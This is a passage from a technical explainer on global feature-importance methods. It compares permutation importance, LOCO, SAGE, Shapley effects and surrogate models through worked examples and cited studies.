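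Grouping by loss doesn't solve GAM's problem with direction either. Amoukou and Brunel give an example, similar to the earlier one with A and H, in which a model outputs X₂ when X₁ is positive or zero and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. With squared error, both features have a loss difference of X₂² in every row, so the two regions look the same. They propose adding the signed differences f − f₋ⱼ to each row's list, where f₋ⱼ is the prediction without feature j, and say that clustering can then easily separate the regions.

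That fix doesn't work in their own example. Both signed differences equal the output f, so the extended list is (f², f², f, f), which depends only on f. A row with X₁ negative and X₂ = 0.5 has the same list as a row with X₁ positive and X₂ = −0.5. If X₂ is symmetric around zero, clustering can separate high outputs from low ones, but it can't separate rows where the output rises with X₂ from rows where it falls. As with GAM, one also has to use the feature's value, for instance by clustering on the slope of the output with respect to X₂.

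## Permutation importance and retraining without a feature

An analyst can also use the loss to score each feature once for the whole population, without grouping the rows as R-LOCO does. The most popular such score is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, ensembles that average the predictions of many decision trees. For each tree, Breiman shuffled one feature's values among the rows that the tree had not trained on and recorded how much worse the tree's predictions became.

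Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a definition that works for any fixed model f. Take two independent rows, a and b, from the population. The switched loss of feature j is

e_switch = E[ L(y_b, f(xⱼ from row a, all other features from row b)) ],

and permutation importance is e_switch − e_orig, where e_orig is the model's ordinary expected loss. Fisher and colleagues mostly use the ratio e_switch/e_orig instead. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference. The ratio is undefined for the switch example, whose loss is 0, so the difference is the version to use there.

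In practice, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Train the model, keeping some rows aside.
2. Compute the average loss on the held-out rows.
3. Shuffle column j among those rows, run the same model again and subtract the original loss from the new one.
4. Repeat step 3 with fresh shuffles and average the results.
5. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

The shuffle is repeated because a single shuffle gives a noisy estimate. Fisher and colleagues remove this noise by using all n(n − 1) pairs of different rows, but with 1,000 rows that takes 999,000 predictions per feature.

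The held-out rows matter because a model can fit accidental patterns in its training data, and shuffling a column of pure noise in that data then appears to hurt performance. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, therefore advise computing importance only on data the model has not seen. Fisher and colleagues prove that reusing the training rows can be safe if the sample is large enough for the complexity of the models being considered. That condition is hard to check for a neural network, so holding out rows is the better practice.

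### Why permutation importance and SHAP disagree on the switch example

In the switch example, shuffling A does not change the output in the quarter of rows where G = 1. In the other rows, A changes sign half the time, which moves the output by 2 and adds a squared error of 4. A's importance is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.5. For B, it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.5. Shuffling G changes its value in 37.5 percent of rows, which adds a squared error of 4 when A and B differ. They differ half the time, so G's importance is 0.375 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.75.

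Permutation importance thus ranks G above B, while mean absolute SHAP ranks B (0.25) above G (0.1875). The features are independent and the model fits perfectly, so neither correlation nor poor fit can explain the disagreement. Squaring the errors doesn't explain it either, because permutation importance still ranks G above B with absolute error, giving 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.375 for G. With absolute error, the scores for A and B equal their SHAP scores, and G's is double its SHAP score.

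The disagreement comes from the interaction between the switch and the two signals. The model can be rewritten as

f = 0.75A + 0.25B + (G − 0.25)(B − A).

Shuffling G scrambles the whole last term, so G's permutation importance includes all of it. SHAP gives G only half of the term and divides the other half between A and B. A and B also get only half of their shares of the interaction, but their mean absolute SHAP scores don't fall, because the gains and losses in individual rows cancel.

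Permutation importance counts the interaction in full for G and again for A and B, so the scores don't divide up a fixed total. Here they sum to 2.75, although guessing 0 for every row would give a squared error of only 1. A's score alone exceeds 1, because using a wrong value of A is worse than having no value. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) avoids the double counting by using Shapley's rule to divide the model's predictive performance among the features.

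### Conditional permutation and LOCO

Conditional permutation importance is calculated like ordinary permutation importance, but it replaces plain shuffling with conditional removal, drawing xⱼ from its distribution given the row's other features. LOCO (leave one covariate out) averages R-LOCO's loss differences between a model trained without the feature and the original model over held-out rows.

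Ewald and colleagues ask what such scores reveal about the data and distinguish two kinds of association. A feature can be informative about the target on its own, or it can add information when all the other features are known. A blood marker might be associated with a disease and still not be worth measuring, because the patient's other tests contain the same information. In the switch example, G is uninformative on its own, but anyone who knows A and B needs G to predict the target. Conditional permutation and LOCO measure the information a feature adds to the others.

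Fisher and colleagues object that LOCO compares two models and therefore doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. They call LOCO "algorithm reliance" because the two models share only the training algorithm. But in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove that conditional permutation importance is exactly twice LOCO for the best possible predictor under squared error.

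Without the feature, the best model predicts the average prediction over the feature's plausible values, so its squared error rises by the variance around that average. Conditional permutation instead uses the prediction for one random plausible value. The squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice the variance, which explains the factor of two. The features in the switch example are independent, so conditional and ordinary permutation are the same, and the LOCO scores are half the earlier permutation scores, or 0.75 for A, 0.375 for G and 0.25 for B.

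This result helps a scientist who uses the model to learn about the population. It doesn't help a bank that wants to know whether its current model relies on age, because a retrained model may use the remaining columns differently.

### What a zero or non-zero score implies

Ewald and colleagues work out when a score proves an association with the target. Their main results are:

| Score | Condition | What it proves |
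|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance is not 0 | Feature is independent of the others once the target is known | Association with the target on its own |
| Conditional permutation importance is not 0 | None | Association given all other features |
| LOCO is not 0 | Both models are optimal | Association given all other features |
| Conditional permutation importance or LOCO is 0 | Optimal models under cross-entropy loss | No association given all other features |

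Cross-entropy is the usual loss for predicted probabilities. Minimizing it requires predicting the target's whole distribution correctly, whereas minimizing squared error requires only the correct average.

They support the conditions with counterexamples. In one, the model is x₁ − x₂, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the target is unrelated to both. All three variables have variance 1. The model's output is always 0, so the expected squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks the cancellation and raises the error to 3. Permutation importance is therefore 2 for a feature unrelated to the target. Conditional permutation gives 0, because x₁ can take only one value once x₂ is fixed.

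Training can produce a model close to this one. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interactions to 7,000 simulated rows in which x₁ and x₂ were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the target. The fitted model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which adds almost no error on unshuffled rows. When x₁ is shuffled, this term alone adds about 0.26 to the squared error, compared with the whole model's test error of 0.01 before shuffling.

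The problem can occur even when features are independent. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are fair coin flips and the target is 1 exactly when they differ (the XOR function). Neither flip alone gives any information about the target, but a perfect model needs both, and shuffling either one makes its predictions wrong half the time. With cross-entropy loss, each flip's importance is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to outcomes that occur. G in the switch example is a milder case of the same problem.

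In the last counterexample, a useful feature has an importance of zero. Suppose the target's average is x₂ and x₁ sets its spread. The best prediction under squared error is x₂, so an optimal model can leave out x₁, which then has an importance of zero under any kind of shuffling. But x₁ shows how far off the prediction is likely to be, which could matter a great deal to an insurer. The paper uses a normally distributed x₁ as the variance, which doesn't work because x₁ can then be negative and a variance can't. Using x₁² as the variance fixes the example.

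Ewald and colleagues conclude that ordinary permutation importance reflects a feature's individual association with the target and is unsuitable for learning what the feature adds to the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue nearly the opposite. They assume that the target is a function of the features plus independent noise, and that no feature is an exact function of the others. The best predictor then uses a feature if and only if the feature adds information about the target that the others lack, so its permutation importance is zero exactly when it adds nothing. For example, if the target equals x₁ and x₂ is a noisy copy of x₁, the best predictor ignores x₂. Shuffling x₂ therefore has no effect, even though x₂ is strongly associated with the target.

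Reyero Lobo and colleagues seem right about the best predictor, and XOR supports their reading. But analysts compute importance for trained models, and the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ came from a trained model with a test R² above 0.99. So a non-zero permutation score for a correlated feature is weak evidence for either kind of association.

### Bike rentals

Ewald and colleagues illustrate the practical problem using a public dataset of bike rentals on 731 days. A random forest predicts the number of rentals from 12 features, such as weather and season, with a test R² of 0.90. Permutation importance and LOCO both rank temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but in different orders.

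Some disagreement is to be expected because temperature and season overlap. A forest retrained without one of them can partly replace it with the other, which lowers both LOCO scores. Permutation importance involves no retraining, so the original forest still uses the shuffled column.

Ewald and colleagues conclude that the top LOCO features must add information about rentals beyond the other features. Their own results show that this conclusion requires an optimal model, which the forest is unlikely to be. They also don't report whether the scores exceed what chance would produce. Their later list of the six LOCO features contradicts their earlier description by leaving out humidity and days since 2011, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

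Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, found a similar disagreement in the hourly version of the data, using 14 features. Temperature ranked high by permutation importance but low when they shuffled each column in turn and retrained the forest. An analyst who kept only the top features by permutation importance might have chosen temperature over the year.

### The extrapolation objection

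Hooker and Mentch mainly object that shuffling creates rows that could not exist. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, permutation importance evaluates its predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the predictions for them depend on how the algorithm extrapolates.

They tested the effect on simulated data with ten features and a target that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. Features x₁ to x₅ all had a weight of 1. When the features were independent, random forests and neural networks ranked these five about equally. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, both ranked these two above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order, since they extrapolate along a straight line and the true relationship was linear.

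A smaller simulation shows how permutation importance can overrate an irrelevant feature in a forest. The target is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Where there are data, the forest's output depends almost only on x₁. In the empty corner with high x₁ and low x₂, each tree uses the prediction from a neighbouring region, where both features may be high or both low. The forest's average therefore depends on x₂ as well. Shuffling x₂ moves many rows into such corners, so x₂ is rated as more important than it is. Neural networks trained on fresh samples of the same kind of data disagree widely in the empty corners, and these erratic predictions also raise the loss.

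One defense of permutation importance is that the score still describes the model. The forest's output does depend on x₂ in those corners, and Fisher and colleagues aimed to measure a fixed model's reliance on a feature, not a fact about the population. They suggest using importance to find features that need precise measurement and situations in which the model may fail. If a laboratory mixes up its samples, for example, a hospital's model will receive other patients' test results, and permutation importance estimates how much worse its predictions will be.

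The reply works for that purpose, but most people who read an importance chart want to know what makes the model accurate on ordinary rows, and predictions for pregnant men don't help with that. Rudin, who co-wrote *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, has since argued against unrestricted shuffling in a paper with Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) calls importance measures based on such shuffling flawed because they make the model extrapolate, and proposes conditional versions.

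When features are correlated, ordinary permutation importance may be adequate for a rough ranking but not for a claim that a particular feature matters. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) compared ordinary and conditional permutation on neural networks trained on 300 simulated rows with 100 features in correlated blocks. The two methods were almost equally good at ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones. But in tests meant to flag 5 percent of irrelevant features, ordinary permutation flagged too many as the correlation rose, while conditional permutation stayed at the intended rate.

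Chamma and colleagues also predicted age from brain scans and social data for 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Of the 66 brain measures that ordinary permutation had identified as important, 16 were not important under conditional permutation. The researchers call such findings spurious, but nobody knows which measures are truly important. Some of the 16 may well be associated with age but duplicate information in other brain measures.

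### The cost of the alternatives

Conditional permutation requires a model of each feature given all the others. Chamma and colleagues predict a feature xⱼ from the other features with a random forest, shuffle the prediction errors across rows, and add them back to the predictions. This works well if the errors have a similar spread everywhere. For a yes-or-no column, it can create impossible values. For example, a row with a predicted value of 0.9 might receive an error of +0.8 from another row and end up at 1.7.

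In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) describe a conditional sampler that assumes normally distributed features, which is fast but handles only numerical data. They also describe one based on adversarial random forests, which accepts mixed data but needs more time and memory. The choice of sampler can affect the results. On the bike data with categories coded as numbers, two software packages gave different conditional scores for year and working day even though both used a sampler that assumes normality.

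LOCO needs no sampler, but it requires training a new model for every feature. With 20 features and 15 train-test splits, LOCO takes 315 models, compared with 15 for permutation importance. LOCO compares two imperfect models, so errors in either can be larger than a small score. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that averaging several models' predictions before computing LOCO reduces this error. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) builds LOCO into an ensemble whose members each train on a small random patch of rows and columns. Some members are trained without a given feature and others without a given row, so the data don't have to be split.

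LOCO takes less computation with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables, because they can predict on a new table without further training. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared two of these models with boosted trees on simulated data with known importances. When features mattered only through interactions, the mean score for recovering the true ranking was 0.73 to 0.75 for the foundation models and 0.65 to 0.71 for the trees. But with 50 features, 1,000 rows and a correlation of 0.9, the trees were better at picking out the relevant features in the interaction-only data.

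Even with perfect sampling or retraining, correlation between features lowers their scores. For a linear model in which a feature has weight β, Hooker and Mentch show that ordinary permutation importance is 2β² times the feature's variance, while the conditional score is 2β² times the variance that remains once the other features are known. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, only 19 percent of the variance remains, so each conditional score is about a fifth of the ordinary one. If the two features are nearly identical, both conditional scores are close to zero. Chamma and colleagues attribute this to the definition of conditional importance and suggest scoring related features as a group.

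### Software and significance tests

Most packages, including scikit-learn in Python and vip, iml and DALEX in R, offer only ordinary permutation importance. Burk and colleagues' R package, xplainfi, adds conditional permutation, LOCO, SAGE and group scores, along with several conditional samplers. It can score one finished model or retrain on many splits to score the training algorithm.

Their worked example has 5,000 rows and the target 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise. The target doesn't depend on x₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, and x₄ is pure noise. For a random forest, ordinary permutation importance is 6.67 for x₁, 1.82 for x₃, 0.15 for x₂ and practically zero for x₄. Conditional permutation gives 3.06 for x₁ and 1.87 for x₃, but only 0.004 for x₂, with a p-value of 0.11. Hooker and Mentch's formula gives a similar drop for x₁, from 8 to 2.88 for a perfect model.

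The right confidence interval for an importance score depends on whether the score describes one finished model or the training algorithm. For a finished model, the analyst can test the row-by-row differences in loss on a single test set. For the algorithm, the scores come from many splits whose training sets overlap, so a simple interval is much too narrow. The software offers a correction, which Burk and colleagues describe as an improvement, though its coverage is still imperfect. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for ordinary permutation importance. Tests of conditional association are better developed, and *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) proposes one with finite-sample guarantees.

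A small p-value also doesn't prove that a feature matters. In the worked example, the LOCO test gives the pure-noise feature x₄ a p-value of about 10⁻³³, even after a correction for testing several features. This is likely because the forest, by default, considers the square root of the number of columns, rounded down, at each split. Removing any of the four columns reduces that number from two to one, which changes how the whole forest trains. Hooker and Mentch's version avoids this problem by shuffling the column before retraining instead of deleting it, so both models have the same number of columns.

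## SHAP averages compared with Shapley values of the loss

Permutation scores don't add up to the loss that a model saves over a constant guess. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE to divide exactly what the model saves. It keeps the Shapley formula from SHAP and changes the payoff. For a set S of features, the payoff is

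v(S) = E[L(f_∅, Y)] − E[L(f_S(X_S), Y)],

where L is the loss, Y is the target, f_S is the model's output after conditional removal of the features outside S, and f_∅ is the average output. So v(S) is the loss saved by knowing S instead of predicting the average for every row. A feature's SAGE score is the average fall in expected loss when it arrives, over all orders of arrival.

The switch model is perfect, so v(S) equals the variance that S explains. Adding A reduces the loss by 0.5625 if A comes first, or second after B, and by 0.75 if it comes second after G, or last. Each value applies in three of the six possible orders, so A's score is their average, 0.656. The same calculation gives G 0.188 and B 0.156, and the three scores add up to 1.

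Permutation importance gives the same order, but mean absolute SHAP puts B ahead of G. SAGE gives G half the variance of the interaction between the switch and the two signals, and nothing else. B gets a quarter of that variance plus the small amount it explains alone.

Recoding a feature doesn't change its SAGE score, as long as the recoding loses no information and the model's outputs stay the same. For example, gene counts and their logarithms get the same score. If the model is the best possible under squared error or cross-entropy, no score is negative.

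### SHAP values of the loss

One can also compute Shapley values of the loss for a single row with features x and target y, using the payoff L(f_∅, y) − L(f_S(x_S), y). These are SHAP values that explain the loss, whereas ordinary SHAP values explain the model's output. Because Shapley values are linear in the payoff, the population average of these local values equals the SAGE score.

A model with a useless input shows how Shapley values of the loss differ from averages of ordinary SHAP values. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal features, let the target be x₁ plus noise, and let the model be x₁ + x₂. Such a model could arise if x₂ predicted the target in the training data but no longer does.

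Suppose two rows have x₁ = 2 and no noise, so the target is 2 in both. In one row, x₂ = 1 and the model outputs 3. In the other, x₂ = −1 and the model outputs 1. The ordinary SHAP values of x₂ are 1 and −1, respectively. In both rows, the average prediction of 0 has a squared error of 4, and the model's output has a squared error of 1, a reduction of 3.

- When x₂ = 1, revealing x₂ first cuts the error from 4 to 1, a saving of 3. Revealing it after x₁ raises the error from 0 to 1. Its loss value is the average, +1.
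- When x₂ = −1, revealing x₂ first raises the error from 4 to 9. Revealing it after x₁ again raises the error from 0 to 1. Its loss value is −3.

Over the two rows, x₂ averages −1, because it reduced the error by chance in one row and increased it by more in the other. Unlike averages of ordinary SHAP values, this average has to keep the signs, because they show whether the feature reduced the error (positive) or increased it (negative). Taking absolute values would give x₂ an average of 2 and count the added error as importance.

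Over the whole population, the scores are as follows:

| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE | 1 | −1 |

The SAGE scores add up to 0 because this model is no more accurate than always predicting 0. Permutation importance doesn't measure the harm that x₂ does, because shuffling x₂ replaces one irrelevant number with another of about the same size, which leaves the error unchanged. SAGE does measure it, because it compares the error when x₂ is used with the error when x₂ is left out, and fixing x₂ at its average would reduce the squared error by 1.

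In the earlier variant of the switch example, where the target is an unrelated coin toss, the SAGE scores become −0.656 for A, −0.188 for G and −0.156 for B.

### Auditing outputs and improving accuracy

Suppose x₂ is an applicant's age, and a bank wants to know whether age affects its credit scores. Mean absolute SHAP correctly shows that age affects them as much as x₁ does. An auditor who saw only a permutation importance of 0 would probably conclude that the model ignores age.

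The SAGE score of −1 would at least raise suspicion, but SAGE isn't a reliable way to audit a model either. If the target is instead x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus noise and the model is still x₁ + x₂, the model gives x₂ twice the weight it should. The benefit of knowing x₂ cancels the harm of overweighting it, so x₂'s SAGE score is exactly 0, while its mean absolute SHAP value is still 0.80.

For a developer who wants better predictions, the loss is the right quantity to divide among the features. Covert and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts the results of a bank's marketing calls. When they shifted the coding of the month by one in the test data, the model's accuracy fell and the month's SAGE score dropped sharply. Mean absolute SHAP doesn't use the targets, so it can't show whether a feature moves the outputs in the right or wrong direction.

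### The sampling algorithm

As with SHAP, there are usually too many subsets to evaluate them all, so Covert and colleagues estimate SAGE scores by sampling:

1. Draw a row with its target, and a random order of the features.
2. Compute the loss of the average prediction on that row.
3. Reveal the next feature in the order. Fill in the hidden features with values from m randomly drawn rows, average the model's m outputs, and compute the loss of that average.
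4. Credit the fall in loss to the feature just revealed, and return to step 3 until every feature is visible.
5. Repeat with new rows and orders, and average each feature's credits.

Using a small number of draws, m, biases the scores as well as adding noise, because with squared error an average of only a few outputs has a higher expected loss than the exact expected output. For the switch example with m = 1, the algorithm converges to 0.98 for A, 0.04 for G and −0.02 for B, however many rows it uses. B's score is negative even though the model is perfect. With the 512 draws that Covert and colleagues used for three of their datasets, the bias would be below 0.001. But with that many draws, each pass through an order of the marketing data's 16 features takes about 8,000 model evaluations.

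*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) removes this bias for squared error without many draws. The method splits the draws into two independent halves, computes the model's error with each half, and multiplies the two errors instead of squaring a single error.

The variance of the remaining sampling noise is inversely proportional to the number of passes. The algorithm can track this noise as it runs and stop when the largest standard error is below, say, 1 percent of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The standard errors also give intervals around the scores, but Burk and colleagues chose not to offer these intervals for statistical inference in their package because nobody had established how often the intervals contain the true value.

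Covert and colleagues compared their algorithm for computing SAGE scores with calculating SHAP values of the loss for each row and then averaging them. The row-by-row approach needed two to four orders of magnitude more model evaluations to reach the same scores, a factor roughly equal to the number of rows in the dataset. They required each local explanation to converge before averaging, and they acknowledge that a looser requirement would narrow the gap. Their own algorithm in effect averages very rough local explanations, each from a single random feature order, and the errors cancel across rows. It therefore saves computation for anyone who needs only the global scores. An analyst who already has accurate SHAP values of the loss can average them to get SAGE scores with almost no extra computation.

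### Marginal removal as an approximation

SAGE's definition uses conditional removal, but step 3 above uses marginal removal. Conditional removal would require sampling the removed features given the values of the remaining ones, for every subset the algorithm visits. Covert and colleagues regard marginal removal as a practical approximation and hope others will make it unnecessary.

The two kinds of removal give scores with the same total, because they agree when no features are visible and when all of them are, but they divide that total differently among the features. As with SHAP values, only conditional removal can credit a feature that the model never uses.

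*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) treats the two versions as separate scores and lets the user choose between them. The method updates SAGE scores as new data arrive and the model changes, averaging each new row's credits into the old scores with more weight on recent rows. For conditional removal, it trains a small decision tree to predict each feature from the others and draws replacement values from the matching leaf.

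When features are correlated, the standard algorithm estimates a different quantity from the one in the definition, and using more samples won't remove the difference.

### Importance as an additive approximation

Covert and colleagues use the same v(S) to compare SAGE with older scores. They treat a list of scores φ₁, …, φ_d as an attempt to approximate the value of any subset by adding up its members' scores:

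v(S) ≈ φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the features i in S.

LOCO and permutation importance concentrate on the full set of features and the sets that lack one feature. Scoring each feature by how well it alone predicts the target concentrates on the empty set and the sets with one feature. SAGE gives weight to all subsets, and its scores solve a weighted least-squares problem with the same weights as Kernel SHAP.

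In the switch example, the loss that a feature saves is:

| Feature | Alone | When added last (LOCO) | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.656 |
| B | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.156 |
| G | 0 | 0.375 | 0.188 |

Each SAGE score is halfway between the other two because this model has only pairwise interactions. With interactions among three or more features, the score also depends on the orders in which the feature is added neither first nor last.

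Considering all subsets of features helps most when features duplicate each other. LOCO gives two exact copies a score of 0 each, because removing one leaves the other in the model. SAGE averages over every order in which features can be added, and the copy added first gets the credit for reducing the loss, so each copy receives half of that credit on average.

Permutation and ablation scores can reflect interactions, so Covert and colleagues' claim that they don't account for them is too strong. G's LOCO score of 0.375, for example, comes entirely from interactions. But these scores don't measure the effect of removing several features together. Removing both B and G raises the loss by 0.44, which is closer to the sum of their SAGE scores (0.34) than to the sum of their LOCO scores (0.625). Sums of SAGE scores also tracked the accuracy of retrained models well in Covert and colleagues' tests.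 However, removing both A and B raises the loss by exactly 1, which equals the sum of their LOCO scores, while their SAGE scores add up to only 0.81. No additive score can match the increase in loss for every subset of this model's features, but LOCO is exact by definition when a single feature is removed.

### Shapley effects

Analysts often have no targets, or want to know only what moves the outputs. They can still have scores that add up to a meaningful total. Shapley effects, which the statistician Art Owen proposed for studying computer simulations, apply the Shapley formula to the share of output variance that a set of features explains:

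c(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S]) / Var(f(X)).

Iooss and Prieur (2017) point out in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that these scores are never negative and add up to 1, even when the features are correlated. Readers can therefore treat them as percentages, unlike mean absolute SHAP scores.

SAGE with squared error gives the same scores, up to scale, if you replace the target with the model's own output. The scores for the original switch example don't change, because the target already equals the output. For the model x₁ + x₂, each feature gets 50 percent, and mean absolute SHAP also shows that both features move the output equally.

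On the switch example, Shapley effects rank G above B, while the variance of the SHAP values ranks B above G. Shapley effects give G half of the interaction's variance of 0.375. SHAP gives G half of the interaction itself, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so G's SHAP values have a variance of only 0.094, against 0.11 for B's.

Shapley effects therefore seem better for auditing which features drive a model with strong interactions. Mean absolute SHAP, however, is in the units of the output, such as dollars, and gives less weight to a few extreme rows.

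Estimating Shapley effects takes many model evaluations, which is a problem if each one takes an hour of simulation. Iooss and Prieur suggest running the simulator a few hundred times, fitting a fast approximation to the results and computing the effects from that. On a standard test function with three inputs, an approximation from 200 runs gave accurate effects, but accuracy fell quickly with fewer runs.

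Gnasso provides confidence intervals for a closely related score. The paper calls the score conditional SAGE importance but measures squared error against the model's output, so the score is a Shapley effect in units of variance. In 100 simulated datasets of 500 rows, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value 91 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the feature. The simulated features were independent and normally distributed, which suits the sampler Gnasso used.

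### Credit for correlated features that the model ignores

Both SAGE and Shapley effects, when defined with conditional removal, can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Iooss and Prieur work out a case where the model outputs x₁ and doesn't use x₂, and both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The Shapley effect of x₂ is then ρ²/2, and x₁ gets the rest. At a correlation of 0.6, the unused feature gets 18 percent, and as the correlation approaches 1, its share approaches half.

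Reyero Lobo and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. They propose a minimal axiom for any importance measure, that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the target beyond what the other features provide. Conditional SAGE violates this axiom. In their simulation, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the target depends on only one of them, but SAGE gives both a clearly positive score. They warn that scientists could mistake such scores for discoveries, and that a list that rates nearly every feature as important is of little use.

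Covert and colleagues had noted this property when they introduced SAGE, and wrote that it may be desirable in some cases. They hint at such a case when discussing marginal removal, which can give race a score of zero even if the model depends on zip code, a correlated feature. Someone checking for indirect discrimination would want race to get some credit.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* also argues that sharing credit with a proxy is not an error. In its example, the target is the product ZW plus noise, where Z and W are independent standard normal features, and Q is a proxy for Z with correlation ρ. Q adds nothing when Z and W are both available, but it helps when only W is. For ρ = 0.9, the Shapley values are 0.635 for W, 0.23 for Z and 0.135 for Q.

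If a hospital can measure W but can't afford to measure Z, Q explains 0.81 of the target's variance. Q's Shapley score is only 0.135 because it averages this 0.81 with zeros from the orders in which Q doesn't help. The hospital would do better to compare models with and without Q, using only the features it can measure. Sharing credit makes more sense when several columns measure the same thing, such as three blood-pressure readings, and the question is how much that thing matters overall.

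Reyero Lobo and colleagues' objection is right for a scientist who wants to know which features add information to the others, and conditional SAGE is the wrong tool for that purpose. But the objection doesn't apply to the scores that most SAGE users compute, because the standard algorithm removes features marginally and gives a score of zero to features the model doesn't use. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that marginal SAGE satisfies their axiom for the best possible predictor, under the same assumption about noise as their result on permutation importance.

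## Surrogate models of the whole model

A global surrogate is a model simple enough to read, trained to imitate a complex model across the whole population. An analyst can take feature importances from the surrogate, whereas SAGE and permutation importance score the features of the complex model without simplifying it. LIME also fits a surrogate, but only around a single row.

The procedure is short:

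1. Collect rows of feature values. They don't need true targets.
2. Run the complex model on each row and record its output.
3. Train a linear model, a decision tree or a short set of rules to predict those outputs.
4. Compare the two models' outputs on rows that the surrogate was not trained on.
5. Read the importances off the surrogate.

For a linear surrogate, the importances are the absolute values of the weights, once the features are on a common scale. For a tree surrogate, *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) describes the usual assumption that features appearing high and often in the tree matter most. A more exact score adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the variance of the outputs.

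### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's. The usual measure for numerical outputs is

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²,

where f is the model, g is the surrogate and f̄ is the model's average output. An R² of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than a constant. The sums should run over held-out rows, because a deep enough tree can memorize the outputs for its training rows. Hall recommends always reporting such a measure, since there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate tree represents the model.

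Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, required a surrogate to match the original model closely before they would interpret any importances. They trained six neural language models to grade school essays, one for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits, Expression and Conventions. They then described each essay by 61 measurable features, such as sentence length and vocabulary, and tried four ways of predicting the neural models' grades from these features. Random forests reached a held-out R² of 0.81 to 0.95. Linear regressions on hand-made groups of features reached only 0.33 to 0.57, even though Hemenway and Wolfe measured these on the training rows, which inflates R². But a forest of 100 trees is not readable either, so they used mean absolute SHAP to explain it.

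A surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss what makes the model accurate. In several regression tasks, *Faithful to What?* (2025) found linear surrogates that closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the targets less well than the network did. Some did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small part of the network's output that a surrogate fails to reproduce can be the part that makes the network more accurate.

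A more complex surrogate can be more faithful but is harder to read. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) add in *Understanding surrogate explanations* that this trade-off is easier when the surrogate covers less of the population. In the switch example, the one-word surrogate "A" matches the model exactly on the rows where G = 0.

### Four surrogates of the switch example

The best linear surrogate of the switch example over the whole population is 0.75A + 0.25B, with an R² of 0.625. Its weight for G is zero, so an analyst who reads the weights would call the switch irrelevant.

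Trees can represent the switch, but the standard algorithm may not find the best tree. It grows the tree greedily, choosing at each step the split that most reduces the variance of the outputs. Of the total variance of 1, a first split on A removes 0.5625, one on B removes 0.0625, and one on G removes nothing. The algorithm therefore splits on A first. It then splits on G, which now removes 0.1875, while B would remove only 0.0625. A tree limited to two levels outputs A when G = 0 and 0 when G = 1. Its R² is 0.75, and it leaves out B.

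Another two-level tree is exact. It splits on G first, then on A where G = 0 and on B where G = 1. The greedy algorithm never finds this tree, because splitting on G first brings no immediate gain. With a third level, the greedy tree also splits on B and becomes exact too.

| Surrogate | R² | Variance credited to A | To B | To G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Greedy tree, two levels | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |
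| Tree that starts with G, two levels | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Greedy tree, three levels | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The last two trees compute the same function as the model, but G's score differs between them. In the tree that starts with G, the variance score for G is zero, although every prediction depends on the first split. Ranking features by their position in that tree would put G first. The features are independent and the calculation assumes unlimited data, so the differences come entirely from the form of the surrogate, the order of its splits and the way the analyst scores them.

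According to *Approximation Trees* (2018), small changes in real data can change a surrogate tree, so its structure may depend more on the particular rows than on the model. An analyst can reduce this problem by generating more rows and labeling them with the model, which is not possible when training on true targets.

### One simple model per region

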